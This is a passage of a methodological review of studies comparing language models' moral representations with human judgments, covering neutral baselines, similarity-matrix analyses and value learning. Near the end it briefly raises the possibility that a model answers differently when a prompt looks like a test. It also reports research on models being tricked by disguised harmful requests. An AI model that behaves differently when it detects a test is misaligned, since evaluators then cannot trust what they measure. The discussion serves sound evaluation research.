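Reblitz-Richardson's neutral twins are a better control, and he shows why they are needed. Suppose a researcher contrasts every concept with the same set of neutral sentences. Let a and b be the average patterns for two unrelated concepts and n the average for the neutral sentences, all of the same length L and at right angles to one another. The two directions are a − n and b − n, and

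(a − n)·(b − n) = n·n = L²

Each direction has a squared length of 2L², so the cosine similarity between the two is L²/(2L²) = 0.5. The concepts look related only because both directions point away from the same neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, using shared neutral sentences, their average similarity was 0.53. When he gave each concept its own matched neutral sentences, the average fell to 0.013. The six moral foundations still averaged 0.26 with their own matched sentences.

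(His check with the standard vignettes used a shared neutral baseline. The positive similarities there, 0.42 to 0.62, are therefore about what unrelated concepts would give.)

He concludes that the foundations share something that non-moral concepts don't. That is true of the non-moral concepts he tested, but they included tense, grammaticality and topic, which have no reason to be related. Six illnesses or six sports might well have as much in common as six moral foundations. He also acknowledges that the shared part could be emotional charge. One of the six non-moral concepts was sentiment, but testing whether emotional concepts resemble one another would take several, such as grief, fear and disgust at spoiled food, each with neutral counterparts.

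For a whole similarity matrix, a partial correlation can remove emotional tone. If x is the model's matrix, y is people's moral similarity ratings and z is a matrix of differences in tone,

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the model's similarity matrix correlates at 0.5 with people's, and tone correlates at 0.7 with the model's matrix and at 0.6 with people's. Controlling for tone reduces the correlation between the two matrices from 0.5 to (0.5 − 0.42)/√(0.51 × 0.64) ≈ 0.14.

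Like the correction for shared words, correcting for tone can remove too much, since people often feel bad about an act because it is wrong. Sentences whose tone doesn't match the morality of the act are more informative. "The surgeon sawed through the boy's ribs to save him" is unpleasant but describes a good act, while "the friends laughed as they shared out the widow's savings" is cheerful but describes a bad one. A model that groups the surgeon with people who help, and the friends with thieves, represents more than tone.

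### Comparing models with people on what they value

Researchers can also reconstruct a structure from a model's answers, even if the model is closed. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements. People sorted the statements into nine columns of fixed size, the top one holding only eight. Each model produced a full ranking, which the researchers divided into the same columns. Neither people nor models could rate everything as very important, so the rankings show how they trade values off. Each model did 20 sorts, ten at each of two levels of randomness.

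The people's sorts fell into three viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (eight), and liberty and accountability (five). Each statement's positions in the three viewpoints are its coordinates, and the distances between statements form the human similarity matrix.

The matrix for a model is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the model's ten sorts to find the three patterns that explain most of the variation. This analysis usually starts by subtracting each statement's average position, so the patterns show how the model's rankings vary from one run to the next rather than which statements it ranks highly. Even without the subtraction, only the first pattern would mostly reflect the average ranking. A model that always gave the same sensible ranking would have no structure by this method. The researchers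 treat such cases as undefined and instead correlate the model's average ranking with each human viewpoint. That correlation seems the better measure for every model.

Their other results don't depend on this step. Some models gave nearly the same ranking every time and others didn't, but consistent models didn't necessarily agree with people. The wording of the prompt also made a notable difference.

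Models may match people's answers better than they match people's similarity structure. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, which used sentences with no particular moral content, models came fairly close to people on ratings of individual sentences, but they agreed with people on similarity structure substantially less than people agreed with each other. The comparison with agreement between people matters because correlations between similarity matrices are often lower than correlations between ratings anyway. Studies of moral items would benefit from the same comparison.

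### Whose judgments?

Researchers who report that a model is "human-like" have compared it with particular people. Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts in English, and the 39 people who checked their AI-written vignettes were mainly doctoral students in computer science and psychology. The check was otherwise good, since it used an equivalence test with a stated margin to show that the new vignettes seemed about as wrong as the originals. Zheng and colleagues studied a more varied group, with people living in 22 countries, but one of the study's three viewpoints rests on five people.

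Yu and colleagues cite research by Mohammad Atari and others in which the relations between the moral foundations varied considerably between countries, and no single higher-level grouping held everywhere. In some samples from outside the West, fairness did not consistently group with care. So a model that places fairness nearer to authority departs from the theory, but it might still resemble a group of people the researchers didn't survey.

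People within one society disagree too, and averaging hides this. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models matched human judgments only where people largely agreed. Testing only those cases would therefore make a model's judgments look closer to people's than they are. The disputed cases are the useful ones for comparing values, but a single average is the wrong standard for them because it hides the disagreement. A noise ceiling shouldn't treat disagreement as noise for the same reason.

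The choice of people matters less when comparing two models, since the researcher can compare the models directly. It matters more when someone asks which model is closer to human values. The least misleading answer is probably a separate score for each group of people.

### Does human-like structure help a system learn values?

If a system and a person see the same acts as similar, the system should need fewer corrections from that person. For example, someone who scolds a robot for stealing sweets would like it to avoid other kinds of theft without trying each one first.

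*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. For each of 20 language models, the researchers gave a simple learning program the model's similarity matrix, which the program used to predict an action's moral rating from the ratings of similar actions. The program could try 25 actions over 1,000 steps, with the human moral rating as its reward, and was then tested on the other 25 without further learning.

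Programs with more human-like matrices earned higher ratings and chose fewer immoral actions, both while learning and on the new actions. As the paper's mathematical analysis predicted, the similarities between familiar and new actions mattered more than those among the familiar actions. This makes sense because the program uses a new action's similarity to familiar ones to apply what it has learned. In simulations with invented ratings, a program whose matrix was too unlike the true one learned worse than a program that ignored similarity.

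An alternative explanation is that better language models have more human-like matrices and are also better at everything else. To check this, Wynn and colleagues replaced the moral ratings with the number of characters in each description, and the human-like matrices were no longer the best. But counting characters doesn't require understanding the action, so models that represent meaning better could still have had a general advantage. The study's ratings of how difficult each action was provide a stronger test, because they are non-moral but still depend on meaning. For these ratings, a human-like matrix gave no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies from person to person, which would make it a weaker control.

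The moral ratings were averages across English-speaking internet users in the United States. The study therefore supports the claim that sharing a group's similarity structure helps a system learn that group's average values. It does not show whether sharing one person's structure helps a system learn that person's values, which is important for a personal assistant.

### How the studies compare with good practice

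| Study | Repeats | Human comparison | Models | Held-out stimuli | Control for meaning and sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Same input ten times | Labels on posts, no ceiling | 14, from three developers | Reddit posts, but also used to choose the layer | Length and tone reported, not removed |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Resampled sentence pairs | None | Three, from one developer | Eight pairs per foundation, plus a second set of vignettes | Neutral twins and non-moral concepts, but not emotion |
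| Zheng and colleagues | Ten runs at each of two settings, and a small test of wording | 35 people, with a check that leaves each one out | 12, from four families | Same 140 statements throughout | None |
| Wynn and colleagues | 100 learning runs per model | Average ratings | 20 | 25 of the 50 actions | Character count as an alternative target |

Studies often repeat the wrong part of the measurement. Yu and colleagues ran each sentence ten times and averaged the activations "to reduce stochasticity", but a fixed model's activations barely vary between runs of the same sentence. Reblitz-Richardson instead resampled his sentence pairs 200 times and retrained the probes, which shows how much the directions depend on the sentences. In the smallest model, the directions were stable from about layer 6 onwards, and he limits his main claims to those layers. However, the resampled sets share most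 of their sentences with the original set, so this is an easier test than using a new set of sentences.

Held-out stimuli are most useful when they come from a different source than the text used to fit the probe. Reblitz-Richardson's probes did almost perfectly on new sentences by the same AI writer, whereas Yu's directions did only slightly better than chance on posts by real people. The two tests differ in other ways, but a probe that does very well on text from one source can evidently do much worse on text from another.

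All four studies also use only one copy of each model, so a difference between two models could come from the random seed alone.

### Internal structure or direct questions

Asking a model what it values is easy and works for any model. In *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues caution that a model may have learned the expected answers from its training data, and that its answers depend on how the question is phrased. They propose asking for word associations instead, because these reflect moral reasoning in people and the expected answer is less obvious. This method is less direct, but it still relies on what the model writes.

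A model may also answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. Measuring activations instead of answers doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, because a test-like prompt might alter the activations too. A researcher could check by placing the same moral story in a questionnaire and in an ordinary task, such as correcting the spelling in a letter. If the similarity structure changes a lot between the two, the questionnaire is a poor guide to the model's normal state.

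The best evidence that similarity structure matters beyond explicit judgments comes from Li and colleagues, who trained models on 251,334 human moral judgments in two ways. Ordinary training on answers taught the models to give the intended judgments, but left their internal categories largely unchanged and made them easier to trick with disguised harmful requests. Directly training the internal similarities consistently made the models harder to trick, even though it improved their explicit judgments less and so would have scored worse on a questionnaire. However, Li and colleagues changed the models' structure, so their result doesn't show that measuring the structure of two existing models would reveal which is easier to trick.

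Other internal differences may have little effect on behaviour. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined six moral systems, including utilitarianism and deontology (an ethics of duties), in 13 open models. Each system had its own direction, but in interventions one system's direction could partly substitute for another's. A researcher who saw only the different directions might infer a difference in moral reasoning that hardly affects the model's judgments.

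Asking direct questions in many wordings is still a better way to find out what a model approves of today than RSA, which can't show which end of a moral axis the model prefers. Internal structure is more promising for predicting what a model will do in situations nobody has asked about, such as how it will respond to a correction or a disguised request. To show that internal structure helps, a researcher would have to predict such behaviour from the activations more accurately than someone could from only the model's answers to other questions.
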